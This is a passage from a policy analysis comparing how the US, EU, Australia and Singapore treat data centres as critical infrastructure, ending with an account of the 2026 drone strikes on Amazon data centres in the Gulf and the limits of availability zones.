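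That claim is too strong, because CISA is the lead agency for both IT and communications, so it is responsible for a cloud data centre even if officials disagree about which of the two sectors the centre belongs to. It is much harder to find out what CISA does about data centres. Montgomery asked Congress to make the agency explain how it treats them within the two sectors. A joint task force of officials and companies from both sectors had worked on supply chain risks since 2018, but it expired in January 2026.

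CISA also classifies infrastructure by function, which may suit AI better. It lists 55 "national critical functions", defined as functions whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would do debilitating harm. "Corruption" could cover secret tampering with a model that runs part of the power grid, which the statutory definition may miss if the data centre keeps working. Neither definition clearly covers the theft of model weights.

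### The review ordered in March 2025

On 18 March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which calls on state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness and orders a review of NSM-22. The National Security Advisor had until 17 June 2025 to produce a national resilience strategy, until 14 September to recommend changes to NSM-22 and related policies, and until 13 December to produce a national risk register. As of February 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find no public copy of the strategy or the register, and did not know whether the recommendations existed.

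The memorandum therefore stayed in force while its future was uncertain. Documents from June and August 2026 still describe a system of sixteen sectors under NSM-22. They predate the wider critical infrastructure drive the White House announced in late November, so they cannot show whether that drive will change the list.

The administration has made larger changes to the bodies around the memorandum. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal arrangements for confidential talks with industry and closed its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Montgomery reports that leaders in several sectors then cancelled meetings and refused to share findings from a cyber working group. The department planned a replacement called ANCHOR, but when Montgomery testified in late April 2026, there had been no news of it since January.

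### Overdue plans and Senator Warner's bill

Agencies have largely not kept to the two-year cycle. When Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on the subject on 10 June, his office said that some sectors had not updated their cybersecurity plans for over a decade (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans*, 2026).

The communications sector's most recent public plan, for example, dates from 2015. In 2021, CISA told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that an update was two years late and that parts of the old plan were out of date. According to Montgomery, work on a new national plan kept delaying the sector plans, and the national plan never appeared. CISA gave the GAO a new communications plan in September 2025 but apparently did not put it online for the companies it is meant to help.

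A plan from 2015 is of little use to the operator of a modern training cluster, and old plans can also distort new rules. When CISA drafted its proposed rules on reporting cyber incidents, it used the sector plans to work out what kinds of company each sector contains. If a plan omits a new kind of business, a regulation based on it years later may omit that business too.

Warner's bill, the Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act of 2026, would require CISA to update all sixteen sector plans within nine months of enactment and every two years after that, but it would not create a new sector. CISA would have to send each plan to Congress within a month of finishing it. It would also have to assess how exposed each sector is to new technological threats, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and weaknesses in AI supply chains.

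A deadline in a statute is harder to ignore than one in a presidential memorandum, but agencies can still miss it. Congress ordered an assessment of CISA's structure and staffing in the defence authorisation act for 2021, and Montgomery says the Biden administration tried for three years to complete it and failed. Sixteen plans in nine months is about one every two and a half weeks. Other lead agencies would share the work, but CISA would have to take part in all of it.

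### Three proposals

The subcommittee's hearing on 29 April 2026 covered data centres, telecoms networks and satellites. Montgomery's main domestic example was an accidental outage in October 2025, when an internal fault in one Amazon cloud region interrupted payment apps, airlines, phone companies and banks for less than a day. He argued that sabotage would have caused a longer and worse disruption.

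Montgomery also said that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63 per cent of the market. ClearanceJobs repeats this as a share of the American data centre market, but his testimony cites a worldwide ranking of cloud providers. Cloud companies rent some of their space from other operators, so the figure is a poor measure of who controls the buildings.

Montgomery asked for a seventeenth sector to cover space systems. For data centres, he wanted Congress to improve the existing system by requiring the explanation from CISA, demanding regular updates to the sector plans, fully funding the agency, and pressing the White House to nominate a director.

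In June, the American Security Project proposed a sector for AI data centres, which the president could create by amending or replacing NSM-22. As lead agency, CISA would publish minimum cybersecurity standards. A permanent body bringing together CISA and the agencies responsible for water and energy would map how the sectors depend on each other. To show what is at stake, the American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in government, where a system's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. It also notes that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre.

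The report offers a House bill, H.R. 5927, as an alternative. The Defense Production Act lets the president give certain orders priority, and the bill would extend powers under the Act to designated AI infrastructure projects. That might get a transformer delivered sooner, but it would be a poor substitute for a sector because faster deliveries don't make anyone responsible for planning a site's security.

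In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued for a much wider AI sector in *The Invisible Backbone*. It would include model developers and their weights, the data centres that run AI, the chip industry, and the platforms that deliver AI services to customers. The report applies a four-part test that CISA proposed for new sectors:

- The sector's assets must serve a common function.
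- Disruption must be debilitating.
- Existing arrangements must be inadequate for managing the risks.
- The sector must benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

The report says AI passes the test. Attackers can poison training data or steal a model's weights, and a flaw in one widely used model can spread to the products built on it. A sector that covered only buildings would not be well suited to any of these problems.

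The table compares how the proposals would treat four kinds of site. The last column follows a plain reading of the current sector descriptions.

| Site | AI data centre sector (American Security Project) | AI sector (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Existing sectors (Montgomery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW training campus | Yes | Yes | IT, perhaps communications |
| AI developer's offices | No | Yes | IT |
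| AI chip factory | No | Yes | IT |
| Colocation centre that clears bank payments | Probably not | Probably not | IT and communications |

Either new sector would probably leave out the payments centre, although its failure would hurt the public soonest. The October 2025 outage was also a failure of ordinary cloud services, so it is good evidence for paying more attention to data centres in general but weaker evidence for a sector limited to AI.

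### The case against a new sector

Officials have turned down two proposed sectors for reasons that may also apply to data centres. CISA suggested evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy as sectors, but the Biden administration added neither to NSM-22. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough.

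The group replies that AI has unusual risks and no existing regulator able to manage them. This answers the objection about the bioeconomy well, but it is less convincing against the objection about space, since AI and data centres overlap with other sectors at least as much as satellites do. Montgomery still wants a space sector and argues that the overlap is the reason to create one, because responsibility is split among CISA, NASA, the Pentagon and others. His argument is weaker for data centres, because CISA already leads both of the main sectors they belong to.

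CISA's staff shortage is a more serious problem. Montgomery cites the agency's own finding that 40 per cent of posts in key areas were vacant, and press reports that the division responsible for working with industry had lost as much as 95 per cent of its staff. The White House proposed cutting another $707 million from CISA's 2027 budget, which would leave just over $2 billion. When Montgomery testified, the agency had gone fifteen months without a Senate-confirmed director. If the same few people took on a seventeenth sector, they would have less time for the sectors they already lead.

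Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Washington has a habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". The American Security Project accepts that resources matter and recommends more money and staff for CISA alongside the new sector, so its proposal relies on Congress reversing the cuts. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a lead agency specifically for AI, which might avoid the bottleneck at CISA. But a new team would have to build expertise and contacts from scratch. Officials at existing lead agencies also told government auditors in 2023 that they had little or no dedicated funding for the role.

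Operators also worry about more regulation. A cloud company that serves federal agencies already has to meet their security rules, and its customers in banking and health have their own requirements. Supporters can reply that a sector label need not regulate anyone, as Montgomery says about space and as the chemical sector shows. But both reports go beyond a label. The American Security Project proposes federal baselines for physical and cyber security, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants enforceable standards. Companies that fear new duties have good reason to worry about those standards, and even companies that would welcome clear rules would need to know which existing requirements the standards would replace.

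The American Security Project also argues that, without a sector for data centres, the planned incident reporting rules cannot be tailored to them. That is a fair point, but the proposed rules already apply to large companies in any of the sixteen sectors, so the biggest cloud companies would probably have to report anyway. A new sector would make more difference to smaller specialist operators, if officials wrote criteria specifically for them.

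A data centre sector might work better than most. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2013 study that found that fewer than half of the sixteen sectors had strong groups of companies actively working on protection. The strongest groups were in sectors with well-organised trade associations, where members faced specific threats. Large data centre operators are few, rich and increasingly worried about attack, so they might take part. However, they could do much of this work together within the existing sectors if the government restored the legal protection for confidential talks.

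Montgomery's proposal looks like the better first step. Requiring CISA to publish its approach to data centres would take little effort and would help Congress judge whether the problem is the list of sectors or the shortage of staff. A separate sector would be easier to justify if CISA turned out to treat data centres as an afterthought in two unrelated plans.

### What Executive Order 14318 did

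President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), is meant to get data centres built faster. It did not turn AI data centres into military installations, though it has been misread that way.

The order creates a category of "Qualifying Projects", which can get loans, grants, tax incentives and faster environmental reviews. A project can qualify if it involves an investment of more than $500 million, has an electrical load of more than 100 megawatts, is relevant to national security or is specially designated, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The category also includes semiconductor facilities and energy projects for data centres, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald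 J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

The confusion may come from a provision about land. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* quotes instructions to the Defense Department to "identify suitable sites on military installations" for the infrastructure that data centres depend on, and to lease available land competitively for qualifying projects. A data centre built on land leased inside a base would be on a military installation, but one built on a company's own land in Virginia would not, even if its campus used 500 megawatts and received federal loans.

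The American Security Project wants to use the order's threshold to decide which AI data centres belong in its proposed sector, so that oversight falls on the largest and most strategic sites. This would be simple to administer, but the threshold was designed to help officials choose which construction projects deserve faster permits. Like the British 1 megawatt threshold, it is a poor guide to how critical a site is, and because it is a hundred times higher, it would miss far more small sites that do important work. The order's national security and special designation routes could bring in some of these sites if officials knew to look for them.

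### Who would respond to an attack

If someone attacked a private data centre in the United States, its own guards would usually respond first, followed by the city police or county sheriff. The FBI would lead the federal investigation if the attack looked like terrorism or sabotage by a foreign state. CISA could send advisers and share information, but it has no police force. The governor could call out the National Guard. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally stops federal troops from acting as police unless Congress has authorised it. The armed forces would still be responsible for defending the country against a foreign military attack.

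Making data centres a sector would not change any of this by itself. It might help if it led the local police to visit the site before an emergency, learn where the generators and fuel tanks are, and agree with the operator on whom to call. Officers responding to a transformer fire should already know whether it is safe to approach and who can cut the power.

Drones are harder to deal with because the people on site have the fewest legal powers to stop them. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a guard who shoots one down risks prosecution under the law against destroying aircraft. Jamming its radio signals breaks communications law, and taking control of it could violate laws on wiretapping and computer hacking. A private operator can watch for drones with cameras, move staff indoors and call the police, but it generally can't legally disable a drone.

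Congress has exempted some government agencies from these laws. The departments of Defense and Energy can stop drones that threaten some of their sensitive sites. A 2018 law let the departments of Homeland Security and Justice protect particular facilities and events from drones. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, extended counter-drone powers to state and local police, subject to federal training and limits on equipment. A data centre's private guards still have no such power. A military base's counter-drone teams might protect a data centre on leased land inside the base, depending on the base and its mission.

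Even a trained police force would struggle to arrive in time. A small drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in two minutes, so officers would need to be at the site already, with the right equipment switched on. Few police forces could station a team permanently at a private building, and a sheriff with one trained team might reasonably send it to a crowded stadium instead.

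Montgomery thinks Russia and China are more likely to use cyberattacks than missiles against the American homeland. The American Security Project expects most physical attacks on domestic data centres to come from people in the United States. It reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have already used homemade explosives against generators and other outdoor equipment. Operators can prepare for such attacks without new legal powers by putting barriers or screens around exposed cooling equipment, keeping spare parts for transformers that may take months to replace, and separating backup generators so that one explosion does not disable them all.

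## The European Union, Australia and Singapore: security duties set by statute

The European Union, Australia and Singapore all impose security duties on data centres by statute, and each has its own rule for which operators the duties cover. The EU's rule depends mainly on the size of the company and the harm its failure would do. Australia's depends on who the customers are, and Singapore's on how much power a site can supply or how much a cloud company earns.

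### How EU states identify critical entities

The EU signed two complementary directives on 14 December 2022, which member states must each carry out through national laws. *Directive (EU) 2022/2557*, known as the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, covers natural disasters, terrorism, sabotage and other risks in eleven sectors. *Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, known as NIS2, sets cybersecurity duties for a much larger group of organisations.

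The resilience directive replaced a 2008 law that covered only energy and transport infrastructure whose loss would affect at least two member states. A 2019 evaluation found that protecting individual assets could not prevent every disruption, because services had come to depend heavily on each other. The EU therefore stopped designating sites and now has member states identify companies and public bodies as critical entities.

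An organisation must meet three conditions. It provides an essential service, it operates in the country and has its critical infrastructure there, and an incident would significantly disrupt that service or others that depend on it. To judge the disruption, officials must consider the service's number of users, other sectors' dependence on it, the severity and duration of the harm, the organisation's market share, the area affected and the availability of alternatives.

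The criteria set no minimum size. A colocation centre that runs a region's ambulance dispatch system could qualify, even with a load of 0.8 megawatts, which would be too small for the British Bill. Officials therefore have to judge each case, and two countries may judge the same kind of company differently. The EU gave inconsistency between countries as one of its reasons for writing the directive.

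States had until 17 January 2026 to adopt a strategy and assess their national risks, and until 17 July 2026 to identify their first critical entities. They must notify each entity within a month of identifying it and review the list at least every four years. A developer could plan, build and fill a large AI training campus between two reviews. However, the directive requires states to update the list sooner "where necessary", and rapid construction would be a good reason to do so.

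### Why Article 8 exempts data centres

An electricity company identified as critical has nine months from notification to assess its own risks. Starting a month after that deadline, it must also protect its premises with measures such as fencing and access controls, prepare to recover from incidents, and report serious ones. Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure, including data centres, from these duties. It also exempts banks and financial market infrastructure, which have their own resilience rules.

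According to the directive's recitals, NIS2 already imposes "at least equivalent" duties on digital infrastructure, so a second set would only add paperwork. States must still identify critical data centre companies, because every other sector relies on them. National risk assessments then cover those companies, which can also get government support. For a large operator, the result is much like Britain's 2024 designation, except that NIS2 already imposes legal duties.

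NIS2 is known as a cybersecurity law, but it also covers a data centre's physical facilities. *Data centre service*, from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the directive's definition of such a service, which includes the structures that house computing equipment "together with all the facilities and infrastructures for power distribution and environmental control". Generators and cooling plant are therefore part of the service. The directive requires operators to protect their network and information systems, and the physical environment of those systems, against all hazards.

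The European Commission made this much more specific in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which applies to data centre and cloud providers, among others. It requires perimeter security, entry controls, protection against utility failures and, for some roles, background checks. A data centre company must report an incident if someone compromises physical access to the site, even if the service never stops. It must also report an incident that could let an outsider extract the company's own trade secrets. That should cover an attempt to steal model weights if the data centre company also owns them.

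The EU's claim of equivalence is fair for burglary, fire and power cuts but less convincing for an attack by a hostile state. Neither directive sets a design basis threat, and a regulator that specialises in computer networks may have little experience of assessing guards and fences. However, Article 8 allows states to set higher national standards for these operators.

Article 8 leaves one legal effect of identification in place. NIS2 normally applies only to medium-sized and larger organisations, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*. That generally means at least 50 staff, or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. But NIS2 applies to any organisation that a state has identified as critical, whatever its size. If the company behind the ambulance dispatch centre had only twenty employees, identification could bring it under NIS2.

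Responsibility can also be split between countries. The state where the infrastructure is located identifies the critical entity, but NIS2 generally places a data centre company under the jurisdiction of the state where it has its main establishment. If a company based in Ireland ran a data centre in Poland, Polish officials could identify the company as a critical entity, while an Irish regulator would supervise its security. The two would have to cooperate before anyone could order physical security improvements, such as a better fence.

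### Late national laws and newer EU proposals

Most member states missed the deadline of 17 October 2024 for writing the resilience directive (EU Monitor, *Directive 2022/2557*, 2022) and NIS2 into national law. In November 2024, the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 24 of the 27 states over the resilience directive and 23 over NIS2. In May 2025, it moved 19 of the NIS2 cases to the next stage.

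These figures cover national laws, not the lists of critical entities due in July 2026, but a state that passed its law late had less time to identify those entities. Outsiders will find the lists hard to check because states have to tell the Commission the number of critical entities in each sector but not their names, and the Commission's report on each state's compliance is not due until July 2027.

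The Commission's newer proposals do more for reporting, supply chains and capacity than for site security. Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2025), a law firm's marked-up copy of the resilience directive, shows the changes proposed in the Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025. The Omnibus would let companies report incidents under several EU laws through a single entry point, which would save time after an attack but would not prevent one. A revised Cybersecurity Act, proposed in January 2026, would let the EU restrict equipment from high-risk suppliers.

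The proposal most relevant to AI sites is the Cloud and AI Development Act. When the Commission announced it in April 2025, it aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It also promised simpler permits and more European cloud capacity for highly critical uses. These measures mainly concern who supplies computing and how quickly they can build, although faster permits would be an obvious incentive for better site security.

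### Australia's customer test

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 originally covered electricity, gas, water and ports. In 2021 Parliament extended it to eleven sectors, including data storage or processing. Parliament then added risk management duties in 2022 and strengthened the government's powers in 2024. The Act designates assets and puts most duties on the "responsible entity", which is usually the operator.

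A data centre counts as critical, whatever its electrical capacity, if its operator uses it "wholly or primarily" to provide a commercial data service to a government body. It also counts if the customer is responsible for another critical asset, such as a bank or a power station, and the service involves "business critical data". That includes personal information about at least 20,000 people, and information needed to run the critical asset. Whether a shared building with one government tenant among forty meets the "wholly or primarily" test could be disputed.

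The operator must also know that it is serving such a customer, and the Act requires critical customers to tell it. For example, a power company that hires a data centre to store its business critical data must notify the data centre. This is a neat solution to the problem British officials have in finding out what runs inside colocation centres.

A company that keeps its data in its own building has no supplier to notify, so the 2024 amendments treat some in-house storage systems as part of the critical asset they support. An electricity company's private data centre can be covered this way even though it sells no data services.

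Operators have to give the government ownership and operational details for a confidential register. They must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects the availability of the asset, and within 72 hours if the effect is less serious. Data centre operators also need a written risk management programme, which must cover four kinds of hazard:

- Cyber hazards include attacks on the computers that control the asset.
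- Personnel hazards include malicious or negligent insiders, so the operator has to identify its critical workers and assess whether they are suitable.
- Supply chain hazards include a supplier that misuses its access or stops delivering.
- Physical and natural hazards include intruders, fires and floods.

The operator must minimise or eliminate each material risk "so far as it is reasonably practicable to do so", and its board must approve an annual report. This demands more than voluntary guidance, but the operator still decides how strong a fence is reasonable. Data centres certified at the strategic level under the government's own hosting scheme are exempt from the programme. Like the EU, Australia exempts some data centres from its general rules on the assumption that another set of rules is good enough.

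### Secret declarations and emergency powers

The Australian minister can also designate an individual asset that falls outside the ordinary definitions. The asset must relate to one of the eleven sectors and be critical to the country's social or economic stability, defence or national security. If publicity would create a risk, the minister can designate the asset privately and decide which of the Act's main duties apply.

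Britain also keeps its list of critical sites secret, but being on the list creates no duties by itself. In Australia, a private declaration can impose legal duties that the operator's customers and neighbours know nothing about. This secrecy avoids drawing attackers to the site, but it also means that nobody outside government can tell how often ministers use the power, or whether they use it only after something has gone wrong.

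The minister can also privately declare the most important critical assets "systems of national significance", after considering how much harm a serious disruption would do and how many other critical assets depend on the system. The government can then require the operator to write an incident response plan, run cyber exercises, look for vulnerabilities or provide information from its systems. These extra duties cover cybersecurity and add no requirements for guards or barriers.

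The Act has no single timetable for reviewing what is critical. A data centre can enter or leave the ordinary definition when its customers change, and operators must keep their risk programmes up to date. The operator of a system of national significance can ask the government to reconsider that status, but generally only once a year.

In an emergency, the minister can authorise officials to demand information from an operator or direct it to act. The incident must threaten serious harm to Australia's stability, defence or security, and other regulatory systems must be unable to deal with it effectively. The 2024 amendments extended these powers beyond cyber incidents. After a bombing or a flood, for example, officials might direct the operator of a damaged data centre to restore a hospital's systems before an online shop's.

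The strongest power lets the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, work directly on a company's computers. It applies only to cyber incidents that the operator is unwilling or unable to fix, and the prime minister and the defence minister must agree to its use. Companies may reasonably worry that outsiders who do not know their systems could make an outage worse. The conditions make intervention unlikely, but the possibility gives operators a reason to cooperate earlier.

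Australia is also working on new legislation for data centres, according to The Business Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. The article lists Australia among countries responding to pressure on electricity, water and land, which suggests that security may not be the legislation's main purpose.

### Singapore's two licences

Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, after a series of outages. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) press release *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) describes the worst of them. In October 2023, a cooling failure at a data centre disrupted online banking and payments for more than 12 hours and caused 2.5 million payment and cash machine transactions to fail. A data centre fire in September 2024 affected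 cloud services used by online shops and other platforms.

None of the three incidents the ministry lists was an attack. Singapore had already amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to cover major data centres and cloud companies, and the new law also covers power cuts, cooling failures, fires and physical security. It creates two licences, both administered by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

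The security licence applies to colocation and cloud data centres with a critical IT load of at least 10 megawatts. It also applies to companies whose basic cloud services earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore, averaged over three years. Licensees must protect their services against physical and cyber threats, prepare to recover from disasters, and report specified incidents and disruptions.

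The environmental licence mainly covers energy efficiency and applies from 3 megawatts. CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* compares that to the demand of a large suburban shopping centre. A large colocation centre will need both licences.

According to the Lianhe Zaobao news report *陈杰豪：数据中心不求容量越多越好 重在创造更大价值*, the environmental rules will cover about 70 data centres, and the security rules will also cover about two-thirds of those because they reach 10 megawatts. The ministry measures critical IT load by the maximum power a site is designed to supply to its IT equipment, so a half-empty building counts at its full capacity. This measure is simple to check, but it has the same weakness as the British thresholds, because it ignores what the site is used for.

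The law is due to take effect in 2027. Operators will then have six months to apply for a licence, and Lianhe Zaobao's *大型数码基础设施拟纳入执照监管 提高安全韧性* reports that officials will tell them beforehand whether they need one. IMDA can suspend or revoke licences. The Business Times reports that IMDA can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher, for failures on security or business continuity.

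Later regulations and codes of practice will set the practical requirements. MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) says that colocation and cloud data centres will probably have separate codes, after respondents asked officials to distinguish between the two. The ministry does not intend to make a colocation operator responsible for customers' equipment that it cannot control. That is fair to the operator, but if an AI developer installs its own chips in a rented hall, the operator's duties may not cover the machines that hold the model weights.

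The ministry has also tried to avoid duplicate reporting. Where the Cybersecurity Act and the new law require similar reports, a company will report only to IMDA, which will pass the information to the Cyber Security Agency. Britain could use the same arrangement to answer Microsoft's complaint about overlapping duties.

### The competitiveness objection

All MPs supported the Bill, but several worried that it would send investment to cheaper neighbouring countries. CNA reports that Sharael Taha, a member of the governing party, did not want limits so tight that "the next generation of AI infrastructure simply goes elsewhere". He asked whether the government had worked out the cost of compliance per megawatt and compared it with costs in rival countries.

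Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state responsible for the Bill, replied that cost mattered but that Singapore had never competed on cheap land or electricity. It attracts work that needs reliability, security and closeness to businesses. "We do not need to host every megawatt," he said, adding that a recent competition for new data centre capacity had drawn more than 20 applications.

The applications show that Singapore is still attractive, but they are weak evidence about the new rules. Operators applied before IMDA had written the codes that will determine most of the cost, and CNA's report gives no cost per megawatt. Tan's broader argument is stronger for some data centres than for others. A bank that needs fast connections to local customers will probably pay for a secure building nearby, but a company that only wants to train a model can choose a country with cheaper power, because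 training need not happen near the model's users.

Even so, the security licence is unlikely to drive such a company away, because the ministry's press release says it does not cover data centres "used solely for the operator's own internal purposes". A developer training its own models in its own building would have to meet the energy rules, but not the security rules that worry some colocation companies.

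### A training cluster with no local customers

Suppose a foreign AI developer builds a 300-megawatt campus, uses it only to train its own models and sells nothing in the country. In Singapore, such a campus would equal almost a fifth of the current data centre capacity of 1.6 gigawatts. The table shows how the main security duties would apply to this campus and two variations on it.

| Use of the campus | EU (NIS2) | Australia | Singapore (security licence) |
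|---|---|---|---|
| The owner trains its own models | Not as a data centre service | Only if the minister designates it | No |
| The owner rents it all to one foreign AI developer | Yes | Only if the minister designates it | Unclear |
| The owner rents most of it to local banks and hospitals | Yes | Probably | Yes |

In the EU, the campus falls outside the definition of a data centre service. Under a recital in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, the law should cover data centre services that are not cloud services, but not in-house data centres that a company runs for its own purposes. A state would also struggle to identify the developer as a critical entity, because nobody depends on the campus for an essential service.

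The developer could still come under NIS2 if it sold access to its models elsewhere in the EU and the law treated that as a cloud computing service. Its duties would then extend to the systems it uses for its own operations, which could include the training campus. Whether NIS2 protected the weights would then depend on how the company sells its models, which has little to do with how valuable the weights are to a thief.

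If the owner rents the whole campus to another developer, the EU rules would apply because the owner would then be providing a data centre service, even if the customer is not local. In Singapore, the owner would be serving an unrelated company from a site well above 10 megawatts, which suggests it would need a licence. But the consultation paper describes the regime as covering services that are provided to users in Singapore and whose loss would probably cause widespread disruption to organisations there. A service for a single foreign tenant may not meet that description.

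Australia's ordinary definition would not cover either arrangement, because neither the owner nor a foreign AI developer is a government body or runs critical infrastructure in Australia. The minister could still designate the campus individually on national security grounds, although it might be disputed whether a company that processes only its own data belongs to the data storage or processing sector. If the minister could establish that it does, Australia would be the only one of the three able to impose duties because of what could be stolen from the campus, even though an outage would hurt no Australian customer.

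The British Bill would cover the original campus automatically, since its threshold for owner-only data centres is 10 megawatts, according to Mondaq. The EU and Singapore exclusions make sense for laws meant to keep services running, but are harder to defend if the aim is to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a model.

Singapore may have the easiest way to fill the gap without changing the law. Because land and power are scarce, the government awards new data centre capacity through competitions, and the new law lets it turn the winners' strategic commitments into licence conditions. Officials could ask a developer to commit to a particular standard of protection for its model weights before awarding it capacity, then enforce that commitment through the environmental licence.

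## The Gulf, March 2026: drone strikes on Amazon data centres

The statutory regimes mostly require operators to prepare for accidents, hackers and intruders, and none requires a data centre company to stop an armed drone. On 1 and 2 March 2026, Iranian drones put three Amazon data centres in the Gulf out of service. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes this as probably the first deliberate air attack on data centres in a conflict.

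### The strikes

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February and killed its leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at the Gulf states.

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), reported in a public log that "objects" hit one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates at about 4:30 pm local time (4:30 am Pacific) on 1 March, "creating sparks and fire" (AWS, 2026). Firefighters cut the power to the building and its generators while they put out the fire, so the backup generators could not keep the site running, whether or not the drones had damaged them.

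A second UAE site lost power about seventeen hours later, on the morning of 2 March. AWS posted its first notice of trouble in Bahrain within three minutes of its notice about that site, according to the copy of the Bahrain notices in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, instead puts the UAE strikes before sunrise on 1 March and the Bahrain damage later that morning. The mistake may come from reading Pacific time as local time.

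AWS did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after it first reported a problem, as The Stack pointed out. It then said drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE, and that another had hit close to a facility in Bahrain. The strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, and at some sites the water used to fight fires did further damage.

Customers lost virtual servers, storage and databases, as well as the control panel they would have used to move their work elsewhere. Kahn lists banking, payments, delivery apps and business software among the services that failed across the region, and The National (2026) adds government bodies. The damage stayed local, and *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) contrasts it with earlier AWS software faults, which had disrupted services around the world.

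### Recovery and later attacks

On the first day, AWS expected recovery to take "multiple hours". On the second it expected "at least a day", and by 30 April "several months". On 15 September it announced that it could not recover data held only in the first UAE zone to fail, though it was still working on the other two. In mid-November AWS still marked almost every affected service in the UAE as disrupted in its log.

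Bahrain fared worse. AWS said it had "exhausted every option" for recovering data that customers had not moved out in time, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). The loss also affected customers of companies that run their services on AWS. MongoDB, a database company, told its customers in early September that their Bahrain workloads were not running and that nobody could move them or back them up, according to its notice *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

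The March strike had disabled only one zone in Bahrain, so it cannot explain the whole loss. Further attacks followed:

- By 24 March, AWS had reported a second disruption in Bahrain. It blamed drone activity but did not say whether a drone had hit the site, according to BTW Media, which relays a Reuters report.
- On 1 April, missiles set fire to the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecoms company that hosts AWS equipment (Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026)). Bahrain confirmed the hit. Dubai denied an Iranian claim to have struck an Oracle data centre there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*.
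- On 21 July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain (Kamiar (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*).

The July claim is the hardest to assess. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, reported that nobody could verify it independently. The fighting had resumed despite a June memorandum meant to end the war. In September, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported the missile strike as fact but attributed the word "destroyed" to Iranian media. It is still unclear which attack, or combination of attacks, caused customers to lose their data.

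### Iran's stated reasons

The Iranian news agency Fars said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. AWS reported only a near miss in Bahrain and declined to comment on the claim. Kahn reports that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any American military computing.

Iran's stated reason changed with each attack. In April the IRGC described its targets as "espionage" firms and the strike as retaliation for assassinations of Iranians, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). In July it said it was retaliating for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Neither of these later reasons depends on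 what the computers in the building were doing.

RUSI still thinks it highly likely that Iran aimed at the UAE data centres. Iran had been hitting targets in the Gulf fairly precisely, and a data centre is large. Tasnim, another Iranian agency, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. The list is good circumstantial evidence, though it appeared after the first strikes.

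RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, to disrupt daily life, and possibly to see whether American or Israeli forces lost any capability. It doubts that Iran knew whether the sites did military work. The first two aims would have made sense even if the sites did no military work.

### Why three availability zones were not enough

AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, which Chan reports are all within 100 kilometres of each other. Zones have to be far enough apart that one fire or flood does not reach two of them, but close enough to exchange data almost instantly. This spacing offers little protection against drones launched from across the Gulf, because 100 kilometres adds little to their flight.

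If each zone has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and failures are independent, the chance that exactly two of the three fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or 0.0297 per cent. The chance that all three fail is 0.01³, or 0.0001 per cent. The chance that at least two fail is therefore about 0.03 per cent, or once in roughly 3,400 years. Even this overstates the risk that ordinary faults will take down two zones at once, because it counts failures that may be months apart. If each lasted a day, they would rarely overlap.

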